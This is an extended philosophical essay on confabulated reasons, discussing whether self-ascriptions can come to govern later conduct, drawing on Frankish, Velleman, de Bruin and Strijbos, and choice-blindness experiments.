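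According to Bayesian theories of decision, a rational person acts on how likely she thinks each outcome is and how much she wants it. If these graded beliefs and desires already settle what she does, her conscious, all-or-nothing beliefs seem to make no difference to her actions. Frankish answers that a conscious belief is what he calls a premising policy. Someone who consciously believes that the train leaves at 10.40 has a policy of using that proposition as a premise in her conscious reasoning. She carries out the policy because of her graded beliefs and desires, which include a desire to stick to it.

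The idea has two main sources. One is the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's notion of "acceptance". As Frankish (2004) explains in *The premising machine*, the book's fourth chapter, to accept a proposition in Cohen's sense is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context. People can accept things they don't believe. In *Superbelief and the supermind*, Frankish (2004) gives the example of a lawyer, Ally, who accepts for professional purposes that her client is innocent, and who may plan the whole defence on that premise without believing it. Frankish therefore counts only some premising policies as beliefs.

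Frankish's other source is Dennett's distinction between beliefs, which humans share with other animals and show in what they do, and "opinions", which people form by assenting to sentences. Dennett had already used this distinction to explain weakness of will as a conflict between what someone's actions imply and what she endorses in words. But Frankish objects that Dennett treats opinions as marginal, with no direct part in reasoning or in guiding action. On Frankish's account, a premising policy commits a person to thinking and acting in certain ways, as well as to saying certain things.

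Frankish calls the non-conscious beliefs and desires the "basic mind" and the premising policies the "supermind". Having a premising policy is rather like being on a diet, which mostly consists in believing that one has undertaken to eat less and wanting to keep to it, so the supermind is not a separate organ. Someone can say she refused a cake because of her diet or because of those beliefs and desires, and the two explanations are compatible. Frankish thinks the supermind is slow but flexible. It can take over when the faster basic mind fails to find a solution, and people can examine and improve their conscious reasoning because they control it.

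He also uses the two levels to explain first-person authority, which he thinks properly extends only to the supermind. When a person ascribes a conscious belief to herself, she is committing or recommitting herself to it, not simply reporting that she has it, and other people should treat her word as a sincere commitment rather than a reliable report. This is close to McGeer's view, but it implies that the shopper has no special authority about anything in her basic mind, such as whatever drew her to the right-hand pair.

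### Jo and the builder

Frankish, in *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias*, applies the idea to a woman he calls Jo. She sincerely says that black people are no less trustworthy than white people, but she consistently behaves as if they were less trustworthy, making small adjustments in many situations. Psychologists call this implicit bias. Frankish thinks much of it comes from beliefs and not just from learned associations, because arguments and evidence can change biased responses, and the behaviour of someone like Jo varies with her goals and her other beliefs. So Jo seems to have two beliefs that contradict each other.

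Suppose Jo considers the evidence that race makes no difference to trustworthiness, finds it strong, and tells herself in inner speech that black people are no less trustworthy than white people. This may not remove her old, biased belief, which may have deep roots. But in this context she is also committing herself to the truth of what she says, which means upholding it and acting in line with it, and she will naturally come to believe that she has made this commitment. If she also wants to keep such commitments, she now has a motive to act without bias. Her belief about the commitment then affects her behaviour much as an unbiased belief would have.

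Her old belief still gives her a motive to act unfairly, so she will keep her commitment only if her desire to keep it is stronger. In Frankish's example, Jo needs a builder, and both Peter, who is white, and Paul, who is black, come highly recommended. She wants the more trustworthy of the two, which, given her bias, inclines her towards Peter. She also wants to keep her commitment, which inclines her to decide impartially, perhaps by tossing a coin. Frankish adds that this second desire may need to be particularly strong here, because wanting a trustworthy builder is reasonable. He says that people ordinarily call commitments like Jo's principles, and call the desire to keep them willpower.

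Hutto (2007), in his review *Mind and Supermind, by Keith Frankish*, describes how Frankish uses the same account to explain why people fail to keep their policies. In weakness of will, some other basic desire overcomes the desire to keep a policy. The parent who has resolved to put the children first may, on most evenings, want the promotion more. In self-deception, a person fails to carry out a policy of judging by the evidence because her non-conscious desire to avoid a painful truth outweighs her desire to find out what is true. Frankish explains both as conflicts between one agent's attitudes at two levels, whereas some philosophers have supposed that there are several agents inside one person. Hutto points out that, on Frankish's account, neither condition is strictly irrational at the basic level, since these people are doing what they most want.

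This explanation is a little too easy because it fits any outcome. If Jo tosses the coin, her willpower must have been strong enough, and if she hires Peter, it wasn't. To test the account, researchers would have to change the strength of her willpower separately and see whether her behaviour changes too. Frankish suggests ways to do this. He predicts that people like Jo would show less bias after reminders of their reasons for the commitment, or after suggestions that integrity and self-discipline are important, and more bias after encouragement to trust their gut feelings. He reports no results. Reminders of the reasons would be a poor test because they might weaken the biased belief itself. Suggestions about integrity don't mention race, so his account would gain more support if those reduced bias.

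Also, willpower can help Jo only when she notices that an action conflicts with her commitment. She can stop and think before she hires a builder. But if she stands slightly further away from black strangers without realising it, she won't correct this however much she wants to keep her word.

### Is telling oneself something a way of deciding it?

Peter Carruthers, who thinks people know their own minds by interpreting them much as they interpret other people's, objects that Jo's inner statement could not be a judgement or a decision. As Frankish reports his argument, only sensory states are conscious. What people call conscious thoughts are sensory images, typically of utterances, which they "hear" in their heads and respond to much as they do to things they hear aloud. On this view, when Jo tells herself that black people are no less trustworthy, she has not yet judged or decided anything.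 Her inner sentence can affect her behaviour only by prompting further unconscious beliefs and desires.

If Carruthers is right, Jo may have no unbiased belief. Perhaps she says that black people are trustworthy because she believes social norms require it. She then attends to her own words, overlooks her behaviour, and concludes that she believes what she said. She is wrong about herself but sincere, and would be affronted if someone challenged her, so she is confabulating rather than lying.

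Frankish concedes that there is a good chance this is correct, but denies that it leaves Jo powerless against her bias. She can still come to believe that she has made a commitment and want to keep it, even if both states are unconscious. This is why he describes the mechanism without assuming that Jo's inner statement is a belief.

His earlier book suggests another reply, though not in these words. A signature on a contract makes a difference only because people recognise it and want to honour it, yet signing is still how someone agrees to the contract. Similarly, one might say that Jo makes up her mind by telling herself something, given suitable background beliefs and desires. A defender of Carruthers could answer that a real decision settles what to do, whereas what Jo does after her statement still depends on how much she wants to be consistent. But a signature doesn't guarantee that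 anyone will perform the contract either, and people often fail to carry out what were clearly decisions.

Carruthers has since adopted part of Frankish's idea. In *Belief and Knowledge*, which summarizes part of his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, he discusses a juror who weighs the evidence and makes up her mind that the defendant is guilty. He agrees that she has committed herself to thinking and acting on the assumption of guilt. But he thinks people who make up their minds this way have often formed an intention, not a belief. A belief is faulty if it doesn't match the world, whereas people try to make the world match their intentions.

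Carruthers describes two ways the juror's commitment could affect what she does. When something reminds her of it, she may simply act on it, as people do with other intentions. Or she may remember making up her mind, conclude that she believes the defendant is guilty, and act accordingly because she wants to be consistent. Only the second depends on anything like the desire Frankish calls willpower. If people usually act in the first way, they will break their commitments mostly by forgetting them, and a timely reminder should help more than a talk about integrity.

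Frankish and Carruthers agree that what people tell themselves can change what they go on to do, so this argument matters less for confabulated reasons than it first appears to. But if Carruthers is right that people must interpret their inner speech before it can affect them, its effect depends a great deal on how they understand their own words.

### What the reviewers dispute

Toribio, in her review *Mind and Supermind. By Keith Frankish*, doubts that every conscious belief is all-or-nothing and every non-conscious one a matter of degree. It seems easy to find exceptions, such as a passenger's conscious thought that her train will probably be late. Frankish can accept some exceptions, because he presents the theory as a reconstruction of everyday ideas about the mind, not a description of how people use the word "belief". Toribio also thinks that he exaggerates his differences from Dennett,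 who compares the conscious mind to a program that runs on a brain doing many things at once and produces a single stream of thoughts. She complains that Frankish never explains exactly how the supermind depends on the basic mind, although much of his argument relies on this.

Hutto presses the same point, and his objection bears on whether self-descriptions can take effect. For Jo to have a premising policy, her basic mind must include a confident belief that she has adopted it and a strong enough desire to maintain it. These are attitudes about her own attitudes, which seem sophisticated for a non-conscious mind. Yet Frankish treats basic beliefs as little more than dispositions to behave, and regards this part of his theory as detachable from the rest. Hutto suspects that the basic mind may not contain beliefs and desires in any serious sense, in which case he thinks Frankish would have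 to adjust his account.

Frankish could say that Jo need only be disposed to behave like someone who wants to keep her word. That seems coherent, but it explains less, because people who ask why Jo lives up to what she said want to know more than that she tends to do so.

### The shopper's policy

Jo considers the evidence before she commits herself and the shopper does not, so applying Frankish's mechanism to the shopper goes beyond his example. But he says that people commit themselves when they ascribe conscious beliefs to themselves, and he assumes that something similar holds for desires. One can infer that when the shopper tells the interviewer that she likes a fine knit, she may take herself to be committed to caring about knits. If she wants to keep her word, she would then have a motive to compare the knits next time. As with Andrews's excuse about the traffic, this can happen even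 if her answer was false when she gave it.

The mechanism could also make her choices really depend on the knit, since she would be reasoning from the premise that a finer knit is better. But if all four pairs are identical, that premise gives her no reason to prefer any of them. Even a shopper who has kept her policy for years might then take the pair on the right and explain again that she liked the knit.

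This explanation applies only if she understands her remark as a commitment of this kind. If she means it only as a claim about that afternoon, she has at most committed herself to its truth, and might defend it to a doubting friend without ever checking a knit again. She might also reason that she should check the knit because she is someone who chooses by it, but she would have to remember the conversation and care about it.

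### Velleman on making sense to oneself

On Velleman's account, people needn't think they have committed themselves to anything in order to act in line with what they say of themselves. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, a collection first published in 2006, argues that the way people think of themselves is partly self-fulfilling. Thinking of oneself as shy, or as interested in jazz, can help to make one so. But other causes must contribute too, and nobody becomes Napoleon by thinking that he is Napoleon.

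Velleman traces the idea to the American psychologist Prescott Lecky, whose book *Self-Consistency* was published posthumously in 1945. Lecky described an intelligent pupil who goes on spelling badly despite years of extra lessons. The pupil once accepted the suggestion that he was a poor speller, and he now misspells words for the same reason he refuses to steal, because doing otherwise would not fit his idea of himself. Velleman thinks Lecky exaggerated, since many things affect how people spell and whether they steal. But he agrees that people have a motive to understand themselves and to be able to predict what they will do. In his view, a reason for an action is a consideration in light of which the action makes sense to the person who performs it. For someone who thinks of himself as interested in jazz, for example, that interest can be a reason to go to a nightclub.

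To show how this motive works, Velleman modifies one of Dennett's thought experiments. Dennett imagined a robot that tells its own life story as the adventures of a character called Gilbert. When someone locks the robot in a closet, it says that Gilbert is locked in a closet. Velleman suggests that a sensible designer would also make the robot do what it has said it will do, since otherwise people might look for it in the wrong place. For example, one of its programs might direct it to the supply closet for batteries while another directs it to the library for a book. If it announces that it is going to the library, its tendency to keep its story true will strengthen its inclination to go there, perhaps enough to decide the matter. People similarly say "I'm going home" at the end of the day to get themselves out of the office.

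The announcement makes a difference only if the competing motives are fairly evenly matched. Velleman describes weakness of will as a case in which they aren't, so that someone declares she is leaving and then stays. Her declaration also makes no difference if she was going to leave anyway. He thinks people invent themselves within these limits, and that in doing so they express motives they really have. According to the publisher's description of Velleman's later book *How We Get Along*, people are like improvising actors who play themselves, doing what would make sense coming from them as they really are. So a shopper who has some liking for well-made things might come to care about knits after saying that she does, while one who only wanted the cheapest pair probably wouldn't.

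The motive to make sense to oneself could also explain why people confabulate. Velleman discusses a 1959 experiment in which Festinger and Carlsmith gave people a very tedious task and then asked them to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. They paid some participants $20 to say so and others $1. Those paid $1 came to believe that the task had been enjoyable, while those paid $20 still thought it tedious. On Velleman's reading, the participants didn't realise how much the experimenter's authority had influenced them. The $20 seemed to explain what they had said but the $1 didn't, so those paid $1 made sense of their behaviour by supposing that they had enjoyed the task. People can't change what they have already done, so they adjust their story to fit it, but before they act they can adjust their actions to fit the story instead.

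Velleman admits that much of the evidence for this motive could also be explained by people's wish to think well of themselves. In a 1975 experiment, teachers told some schoolchildren that they were tidy and others that they ought to be. The first group dropped much less litter, and the improvement lasted, while the second group soon went back to littering as before. But "tidy" is a compliment, and the children may have wanted to keep deserving it.

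Velleman therefore looks for cases in which the self-description isn't flattering. In a 1974 study, Zillman and colleagues had someone anger the participants, who then exercised vigorously and had a chance to retaliate. Those who had to wait longer after exercising retaliated more intensely. The researchers proposed that these people were still agitated from the exercise but no longer realised it, so they thought they were angrier than they were and acted accordingly. A later study found that people do go through a period when they are still physically aroused by exercise but no longer notice it. These findings are better evidence for Velleman's view, although the people who waited longer also had more time to brood on the insult.

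He also discusses a 1962 experiment in which Aronson and Carlsmith told some participants that they were doing badly on a test, and then that they had begun to do well. When these participants could redo the later answers, they changed more of them than people who were told they had done badly throughout, as if they preferred to fail consistently. Other researchers have only sometimes reproduced this result. The most persuasive replication involved people who were already fairly sure of their low opinion of themselves, and the psychologist William Swann has suggested that people act to confirm a view of themselves only when they are fairly sure of it. If so, a reason that the shopper invented a moment ago should have little effect on her unless she repeats it often enough to become sure of it.

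### Telling the two accounts apart

The case of Lecky's pupil shows most clearly how Velleman's account differs from Frankish's. Nobody commits to spelling badly, so the pupil can't be misspelling words to honour a commitment. On Frankish's account, he might take it as a premise that he is a poor speller and conclude that he should use a dictionary or that practice is pointless, but this would give him no motive to misspell a word he knows. On Velleman's account, he does have such a motive, though perhaps a weak one.

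Frankish and Velleman should also disagree about what happens when people fail to live up to what they have said. If the shopper notices that she has bought a coarse pair, she can make sense of herself again by deciding she never cared much about knits. This would satisfy the motive Velleman describes as well as buying a finer pair next time would. It would not satisfy a desire to keep her commitment, since she would be giving it up. So if Velleman is right, people should readily change their stories after a lapse, especially ones they were never sure of. If Frankish is right, those who care most about keeping their word should tend to change their behaviour instead.

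A researcher could also test the accounts with a description that is neither a compliment nor a commitment. Suppose an interviewer persuades the shopper that she took the right-hand pair because of its position. On Velleman's account, taking the rightmost pair would now make sense to her, so she should feel some pull to do it again. Frankish's account gives no reason to expect this. However, she might resist the pull to avoid looking foolish, so a harmless habit would make a better test. The interviewer could tell some shoppers, falsely, that they usually look at the lighter colours first. If those shoppers then began to do so more often than others, without thinking they ought to, the result would favour Velleman's account.

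## When a confabulated reason becomes true: the argument and its critics

Suppose that, to keep a commitment or to make sense to herself, a shopper starts to act on a reason she made up. Derek Strijbos and Leon de Bruin have asked what then happens to her first-person authority. They described such a shopper in 2015 and named her Josephine in *Does Confabulation Pose a Threat to First-Person Authority?* (de Bruin and Strijbos 2019), which defends their argument against two critics.

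### Josephine's stockings

Josephine takes part in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment. She picks the pair on the far right because of its position, but she says, and believes, that she picked it for its superior knit. From then on she buys only stockings with that knitting pattern, and she recommends them to her friends and on blogs. When someone tells her what really caused her choice, she answers that she had never thought about which stockings she preferred until the experiment, when she noticed the beautiful pattern. It stayed with her, and she chose it again each time she needed a new pair.

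The argument that de Bruin and Strijbos build on this case runs roughly as follows:

1. People have authority about their own minds as long as they generally keep their words and their conduct in line, by changing one or the other when the two come apart.
2. So whether a self-ascription deserves authority depends partly on what the speaker does after making it.
3. As an explanation of her first choice, Josephine's statement is false. Nothing she does later can change that, so she has no authority when she gives the knit as her reason on that day.
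4. But she can say "I like stockings with this kind of knit" again on other days, and each time she will be talking about what she likes then.
5. Since the experiment, she has brought what she buys and recommends into line with this statement.
6. So when she makes the statement now, she has authority, even though she had no grounds for it the first time.

The argument depends on the distinction between a type of statement and its tokens, which are the particular occasions when somebody makes it. De Bruin and Strijbos think that the token Josephine produced in the experiment lacks authority, but that she can earn authority for later tokens of the same type.

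Someone who thinks authority comes from accurate knowledge will reject the first step but can still agree that Josephine's statement has become true. They will say that she has authority now because she now knows what she likes, and that how she came to like it makes no difference.

### Upward and downward self-regulation

Josephine regulates herself upward when she brings her purchases into line with her praise of the knit. She could also regulate herself downward, by changing what she says instead. If she repeated the experiment, she might say that she probably took the right-hand pair because of its position. De Bruin and Strijbos think that people who had accepted the experimenters' explanation would be likely to say this, but they cite no evidence.

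Downward self-regulation wouldn't vindicate what she said in the first experiment, but it would show that she knows when her reports about knits are unreliable, which gives other people more reason to trust them in an ordinary shop. On this account, authority depends on a skill that people exercise over time, and a person can have it in some situations but not others. Someone's friends may believe most of what she says about herself, but not when she is drunk or trying to impress people.

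### Confabulation or self-constitution?

In a footnote to their 2015 article, Strijbos and de Bruin suggest, more boldly, that the shopper may not have confabulated. Her answer may have been self-constitution, in which she made herself into someone who prefers that knit. She might have stumbled on the preference during the experiment, at a moment she wasn't fully aware of. In that case, they say, it would still be true that she chose the pair because she favoured its knit.

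This seems to conflate two possibilities. If she came to like the knit before she chose, and chose the pair for that reason, her answer was simply correct, but that isn't the case they described, in which position decides the choice. If she came to like it afterwards, she may have given herself a reason for later purchases, but she still had no basis for her account of the first one. By the definition that Strijbos and de Bruin adopt, she confabulated. She may also have constituted a preference, since "confabulation" describes how she arrived at her answer and "self-constitution" describes what came of it. The 2019 article is more cautious and denies that later conduct can "miraculously" make a false claim about the past true.

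Strijbos and de Bruin also want to widen the meaning of "confabulation". They suggest that people confabulate, in part, when they ascribe a judgement to themselves and then can't act in line with it. They were thinking of patients with severe memory disorders, who invent answers, can't live up to them and take no precautions against inventing more. But if two shoppers invent the same answer in the same way, and only one thinks about knits again, it would be odd to say the other confabulated more. It is clearer to use the word only for the ill-grounded answer, and to ask separately whether the speaker lived up to it.

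### Scaife's sceptical argument

The philosopher Robin Scaife thinks that studies of confabulation should make people doubt their self-knowledge in general. De Bruin and Strijbos set out his argument in three steps:

1. People sometimes give inaccurate accounts of how they made a decision.
2. They can't reliably tell, from their own point of view, which of their accounts are accurate.
3. So if they have only their own point of view to go on, they can never be certain that their self-knowledge is accurate.

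The philosophers Fiala and Nichols challenge the second step by claiming that people are less confident when they confabulate. Scaife replies by citing experiments in which Johansson and colleagues secretly switched people's choices and asked them to explain choices they hadn't made. The researchers compared features such as how quickly people answered, how long they spoke and how often they paused or laughed, and found no evidence that people were less confident when they confabulated. Someone might still object that the possibility that one is confabulating is no more worrying than the possibility that one is a brain in a vat. Scaife answers that nobody has any evidence of being a brain in a vat, while there is a good deal of evidence that people confabulate.

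Even so, he concludes only that people can't be certain. Someone who can't tell their few false memories from their true ones can still rely on memory most of the time. Self-knowledge depends on how often people confabulate, and the studies of how people choose homes and films suggest that this varies greatly from person to person.

De Bruin and Strijbos reply differently. They accept that people may be unable to tell from the inside when they are confabulating, but they point out that other people can help them notice. If Josephine praises one knit and keeps buying another, her friends can tell her so. De Bruin and Strijbos also say that the confabulation experiments give no reason to doubt that people can bring their words and conduct back into line, because the experiments were not designed to test this.

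But people don't always accept correction. Before revealing the switches, Johansson and colleagues asked participants whether they would notice a switch in a similar experiment, and 85% of those who had noticed nothing thought they would. When told about the switches, they were very surprised, and some questioned whether the researchers had switched anything. De Bruin and Strijbos expect that a video of the switch would persuade such people, but they don't report that anyone has tried this.

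Friends can also correct some mistakes more easily than others. Nisbett and Bellows's outsiders made much the same mistakes as the readers they were guessing about, so Josephine's friends would probably not have guessed that position decided her first choice. But they can compare what she buys with what she says she likes. The reply to Scaife is therefore much stronger for claims about how someone is disposed to choose than for claims about what caused a past choice.

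### Is it enough to know what one chose?

Lisa Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, defends the shoppers' self-knowledge without appealing to anything they do later. She imagines three shoppers who all take the right-hand pair and say they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia believed it was the brightest, perhaps because its position made it look that way, and chose it for that reason. She is wrong about the stockings but right about why she chose them. Roberto chose the pair because of its position and thought of the brightness only when the interviewer asked, so he is confabulating. Swati also chose it because of its position, but she thinks the interviewer is asking for a good reason to choose the pair, not how she came to choose it.

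Bortolotti argues that even Roberto knows his own mind in an important sense. He knows what he chose and sincerely endorses the choice, though he doesn't know how it came about. She thinks requiring that knowledge would be "implausibly demanding", since people can often find out about such influences only through scientific research. Requiring his later behaviour to fit his statement would also be too demanding, in her view. If someone praises a pair of stockings for its softness and doesn't take the softest pair next time, Bortolotti would conclude that he has no settled criteria for choosing stockings, not that he failed to know his own mind.

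De Bruin and Strijbos raise two difficulties. First, Sylvia and Roberto differ only in when they formed the belief about brightness, and we can't find that out by asking them, because the reliability of their reports is in question. Second, Carruthers has suggested that the shoppers not only confabulate an explanation but also credit themselves with a judgement about the stockings that they never made. If Carruthers is right, Bortolotti can't assume that Roberto knows his attitudes just because he reports them sincerely.

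Neither difficulty refutes her. Sylvia and Roberto can differ even if nobody can detect the difference, and Carruthers's suggestion is disputed. De Bruin and Strijbos are more convincing when they turn from self-knowledge to authority. They agree that hardly anyone cares whether people live up to what they say about stockings. But if a father says that he loves his children equally, or an employer says that discrimination is wrong, other people will judge the statement partly by how he later behaves.

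Bortolotti is right that a preference can be real and brief. Someone may truthfully say on Monday that she likes the softest pair of stockings, and have changed her mind by Friday. But if she says that she chooses stockings for their softness, she is making a claim about how she generally chooses, so what she does on Friday is evidence for or against it. Asking for this evidence doesn't impose an extra standard of consistency on her.

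The two sides agree that confabulating can change people. Bortolotti, citing Strijbos and de Bruin, suggests that people who see themselves as choosing for good reasons may become more likely to do so. She thinks confabulated explanations support people's sense that they are competent and coherent, which helps them persist with their goals. For example, she cites a 2005 study by Wells and Iyengar in which graduates looking for work felt better about their prospects, and were more likely to get desirable job offers, if they played down how much their preferences had changed. (People with good prospects may also find it easier to feel consistent.) But this kind of benefit doesn't depend on which reason a person gives. A shopper who credits the brightness could feel just as competent as one who credits the knit, and both might never think about brightness or knits again.

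### Regulating oneself with the wrong explanation

Someone with the wrong explanation of their behaviour may try to change the wrong things, like the smoker who blames the taste of his cigarettes. De Bruin and Strijbos partly accept this. They think that living up to what we say about ourselves takes deep knowledge of what causes our behaviour and what would change it. In theory, someone could always be wrong about what caused her decisions and always right about what would follow from them, but they find this highly implausible. So if Scaife is right about how badly people understand the causes of their behaviour, De Bruin and Strijbos expect this to weaken people's ability to regulate themselves.

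Bortolotti gives the example of a company director who hires Tim over Arya and sincerely explains that Tim was more confident and had more relevant experience. In fact Arya did just as well on both counts, and the director chose Tim because of an implicit bias. *Confabulation*, a post on the Brains blog, tells a version of this story in the first person, and its narrator adds that the ill-grounded explanation makes the bias harder to detect. The director may sincerely resolve to keep hiring for confidence and experience, but the same bias will affect how confident the next candidates seem to her.

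The director's case differs from Josephine's. In an ordinary shop, where the pairs really differ, Josephine can look for the knit she likes, and the position of the stockings need not get in her way, even if she doesn't understand what happened in the experiment. The director's bias, however, will influence her whenever she judges candidates of different backgrounds, and it works against the reason she gave. So the worry is most serious when the hidden cause of the first choice still influences later choices and conflicts with the stated reason.

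De Bruin and Strijbos expect other people to step in when someone becomes too unreliable. But they admit that this may not always happen, because people also judge a self-explanation by whether it lets the speaker save face and keep other people's trust. The director's colleagues, for example, may be content with what she said about Tim. De Bruin and Strijbos consider it an open question whether people are critical enough of one another's reasons in practice.

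Another remedy could work even if neither the director nor her colleagues see through her explanation. Strijbos and de Bruin imagine a woman called Sarah, who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but whose results on an implicit bias test suggest that she thinks otherwise. They suggest that she might change how she handles job applications. She could do this because she has read about bias in general, even if she hasn't noticed it affecting any of her own decisions. Similarly, the director could hide candidates' names and photographs when she reads their applications. This would help her to hire for experience, as she says she does, even if she never finds out why she chose Tim.

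### Justifying instead of explaining

Scaife and Bortolotti both assume that people who confabulate are mostly trying to say what caused their choices or attitudes. Bergamaschi Ganapini (2019), in *Confabulating Reasons*, thinks instead that confabulations are mainly arguments people offer to justify their attitudes, and only secondarily descriptions of their psychology. In her view, they come from a general capacity for producing arguments, which evolved to show others that we reason well and are reliable sources of information.

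This would explain why shoppers reacted so oddly when the interviewer asked about position. Position could easily have caused their choice, but it wasn't a reason for it. Ganapini also discusses a 61-year-old man with a damaged memory of his own life, who had been married for more than thirty years but said it had been about four months. When somebody pointed out that he had four grown-up children, he said they were adopted. He was defending his belief that he was newly married against an objection, not describing how he had come to hold it.

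Keeling's rival view is that confabulators want to name their motivating reasons. The shoppers' answers fit this view as well as they fit Ganapini's, since a fine knit could both motivate a choice and justify it. The man's answer fits Ganapini's account better, but he was answering a challenge, and shoppers who are simply asked why they chose a pair may be doing something different.

If Ganapini is right, it is easier to see how a confabulated reason could apply to later choices. A cause may operate only once, but if a fine knit justifies taking this pair, it also counts in favour of a finely knitted pair in another shop. Anyone who gives that justification and then ignores the knit next time owes some explanation of the difference. But a person who mainly wants to look reasonable to whoever is asking can give a new reason each time, as long as nobody remembers the old one. So Ganapini's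 view also suggests why many confabulated reasons might not bind people.

### When consistency makes things worse

In *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, Jefferson (2018) asks whether it is good for people to live up to reasons they have made up. She starts with an example from the philosopher Jesse Summers, in which a man gives money to a beggar out of fear and then tells himself he did it because it is good to help people in need. If he then sees another beggar, he will feel some pressure to give again. He could escape the pressure by deciding that this beggar isn't really suffering, or that he only meant to help when he had spare cash. But if he gives, his false explanation has made him more generous.

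Jefferson then reverses the example. She walks past a beggar in icy rain without giving him anything, and a moment later sees a friend give him money. This threatens her picture of herself as a caring person, so she tells herself that he would only have spent the money on drugs. The next time she sees a beggar, the same desire for consistency will encourage her to walk past. Both explanations may be false, and both make the speaker look good. In Jefferson's view, one is beneficial and the other harmful because of the moral principle the speaker endorses by giving each explanation.

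She thinks people can slide a long way like this. Someone tells a small lie and decides that everybody lies in such situations, which makes a slightly bigger lie seem acceptable, and so on. She mentions a scenario in which a consultant overcharges clients by an amount too small to trouble him, gets used to it, and charges for more and more time he hasn't worked. People like this adjust their standards to fit their behaviour when they should do the opposite.

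Jefferson expects these effects, good or bad, to be strongest when people are both explaining and justifying what they did. Suppose a woman refuses to lend money to a friend and blames envy, when she was really worried about her finances. She has endorsed no principle that she would have to live up to. That seems right about commitments, but Velleman would still expect some pull towards acting enviously, as with the pupil who thought of himself as a bad speller. Jefferson also worries that people who describe their failings accurately, for example by admitting to being a bit of a coward, may find it harder to do better.

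Her argument doesn't refute de Bruin and Strijbos, who are concerned with authority, not virtue. If a man says he never gives to beggars because they spend the money on drugs, and he never does, we can take his word for what he thinks and still believe he is wrong. A more serious problem for them is that people can also keep their words and deeds consistent by revising the reason each time, as Bulstrode does in *Middlemarch*. De Bruin and Strijbos say they would distrust anyone who convincingly explained away every inconsistency. In their view, a trustworthy person can also admit mistakes and is curious about possible inconsistencies. But other people will catch a skilled rationaliser only if they remember which reasons he gave before.

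### A test for whether a stated reason governs conduct

None of these philosophers says exactly what evidence would show that a stated reason had come to govern someone's conduct. One can build a test from their arguments, though. A stated reason governs later conduct if it meets two conditions:

1. Changing the reason, while holding the first choice fixed, changes later choices in new situations, in the direction that the reason implies.
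2. The person who gave the reason, or someone else, notices departures from it and corrects them.

To check the first condition, a researcher might find 200 shoppers who have all taken the right-hand pair from a row of identical stockings. She then uses leading questions to get a random half to say they chose the pair for its knit and the other half to say they chose it for its colour. A month later she offers each shopper several new pairs in shuffled positions. The pair with the finest knit is not the one with the nicest colour. If the shoppers who credited the knit now choose fine knits more often than the others, the reason they gave has affected their later choices.

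The first choice has to be the same for everyone because shoppers who took different pairs might have had different tastes all along. The later choices have to be new ones because people often stick with what they chose before. A shopper who buys the same pair every month may do so out of habit, in which case she would have bought it whatever reason she had given.

It isn't enough, either, for a stated reason to predict what someone does. A shopper who has always liked fine knits will probably mention the knit when an interviewer asks about her choice and go on buying fine knits. Her answer predicts her behaviour, but she would have behaved the same way if nobody had asked.

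We can't tell from Josephine's story whether her reason meets the first condition. By her own account, she noticed a beautiful pattern and it stayed with her. Perhaps noticing the pattern led her both to praise it and to buy fine knits afterwards, and she would have bought them just as often if she had said nothing. To test this, the researcher would need a third group of shoppers who look closely at the knit but never give it as their reason. If they go on to buy as many fine knits as the shoppers who gave that reason, then noticing the knit explains the later purchases.

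The second condition is needed because a reason could change later choices without the speaker holding herself to it. Talking about knits might bring them to mind in the next shop, much as learning "ocean–moon" made students more likely to name Tide. To tell the difference, the researcher has to see what happens when a shopper slips. Suppose she picks up a coarse pair in poor light and a friend points it out. She might put it back, or explain that she needs something hard-wearing for a walking holiday. In either case, she is treating the knit as a standard that applies to her. If she instead decides that she never cared about knits, she is correcting what she said rather than what she did. If she does this nearly every time, she may be admirably honest, but the reason she gave isn't governing what she does.

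A reason can meet both conditions even if it had nothing to do with the first choice, and even if it is a bad reason, like the one about beggars and drugs. It can also meet them to different degrees. For example, it might decide only the closest choices, or the speaker might correct only the lapses that other people point out.

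## Choice-blindness experiments and lasting changes of attitude

Nisbett and Wilson had to infer from many shoppers' choices that the shoppers were making up their reasons. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to catch individuals doing it. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter then used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had not chosen, and asked why they had preferred it.

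Each participant saw fifteen pairs of photographs, and the experimenter switched three of them. People noticed only 13% of the switches straight away. *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* (Sivén, Strandberg and colleagues, 2016) gives a total of about 25%, which includes switches detected by people who said afterwards that something had seemed odd. When people missed a switch, they accepted the wrong photograph and explained why they had chosen it, mentioning the woman's smile or dark hair, for example. The researchers use the term "choice blindness" for failing to notice that someone has secretly switched one's choice or answer, and often defending the switched one.

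Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, lists later experiments that also found choice blindness with men's faces, the taste of jam, the smell of tea and financial decisions. The participants were explaining choices they hadn't made, so the reasons they gave can't have led to those choices. To find out whether participants come to hold such reasons, researchers have to question them again.

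### Choosing between the same faces twice

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, had 40 people choose one face from each of fifteen pairs and explain six of their choices, three of which the experimenter had switched. The participants rated the faces in those six pairs, chose again from all fifteen pairs, and then rated every face on its own. They detected about a third of the switches at some point.

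When the experimenter hadn't switched their first choice, people picked the same face again 93% of the time. This fell to 57% after a switch, and to 44% when they hadn't noticed the switch. So people who didn't notice the switch were more likely to pick the face they had turned down than the one they had chosen. They also rated the turned-down faces higher at the end than turned-down faces from unswitched pairs.

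People often come to like things simply by looking at them for longer, and participants held the rejected face while explaining a switched choice. In a second experiment, the researchers gave 20 people a rejected face to look at for ten seconds without pretending that they had chosen it. These people stuck to their first choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% among 20 others whom the experimenter had tricked. The groups were small and the difference only just reached statistical significance, but it suggests that looking longer doesn't fully explain the change. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the change came from believing that one had chosen a face and how much from having explained why.

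### Does choosing change preferences or reveal them?

Psychologists have claimed since the 1950s that people come to like what they have chosen. In the usual experiment, people rate a set of things, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The rating of the chosen thing tends to rise, and the rating of the rejected one tends to fall.

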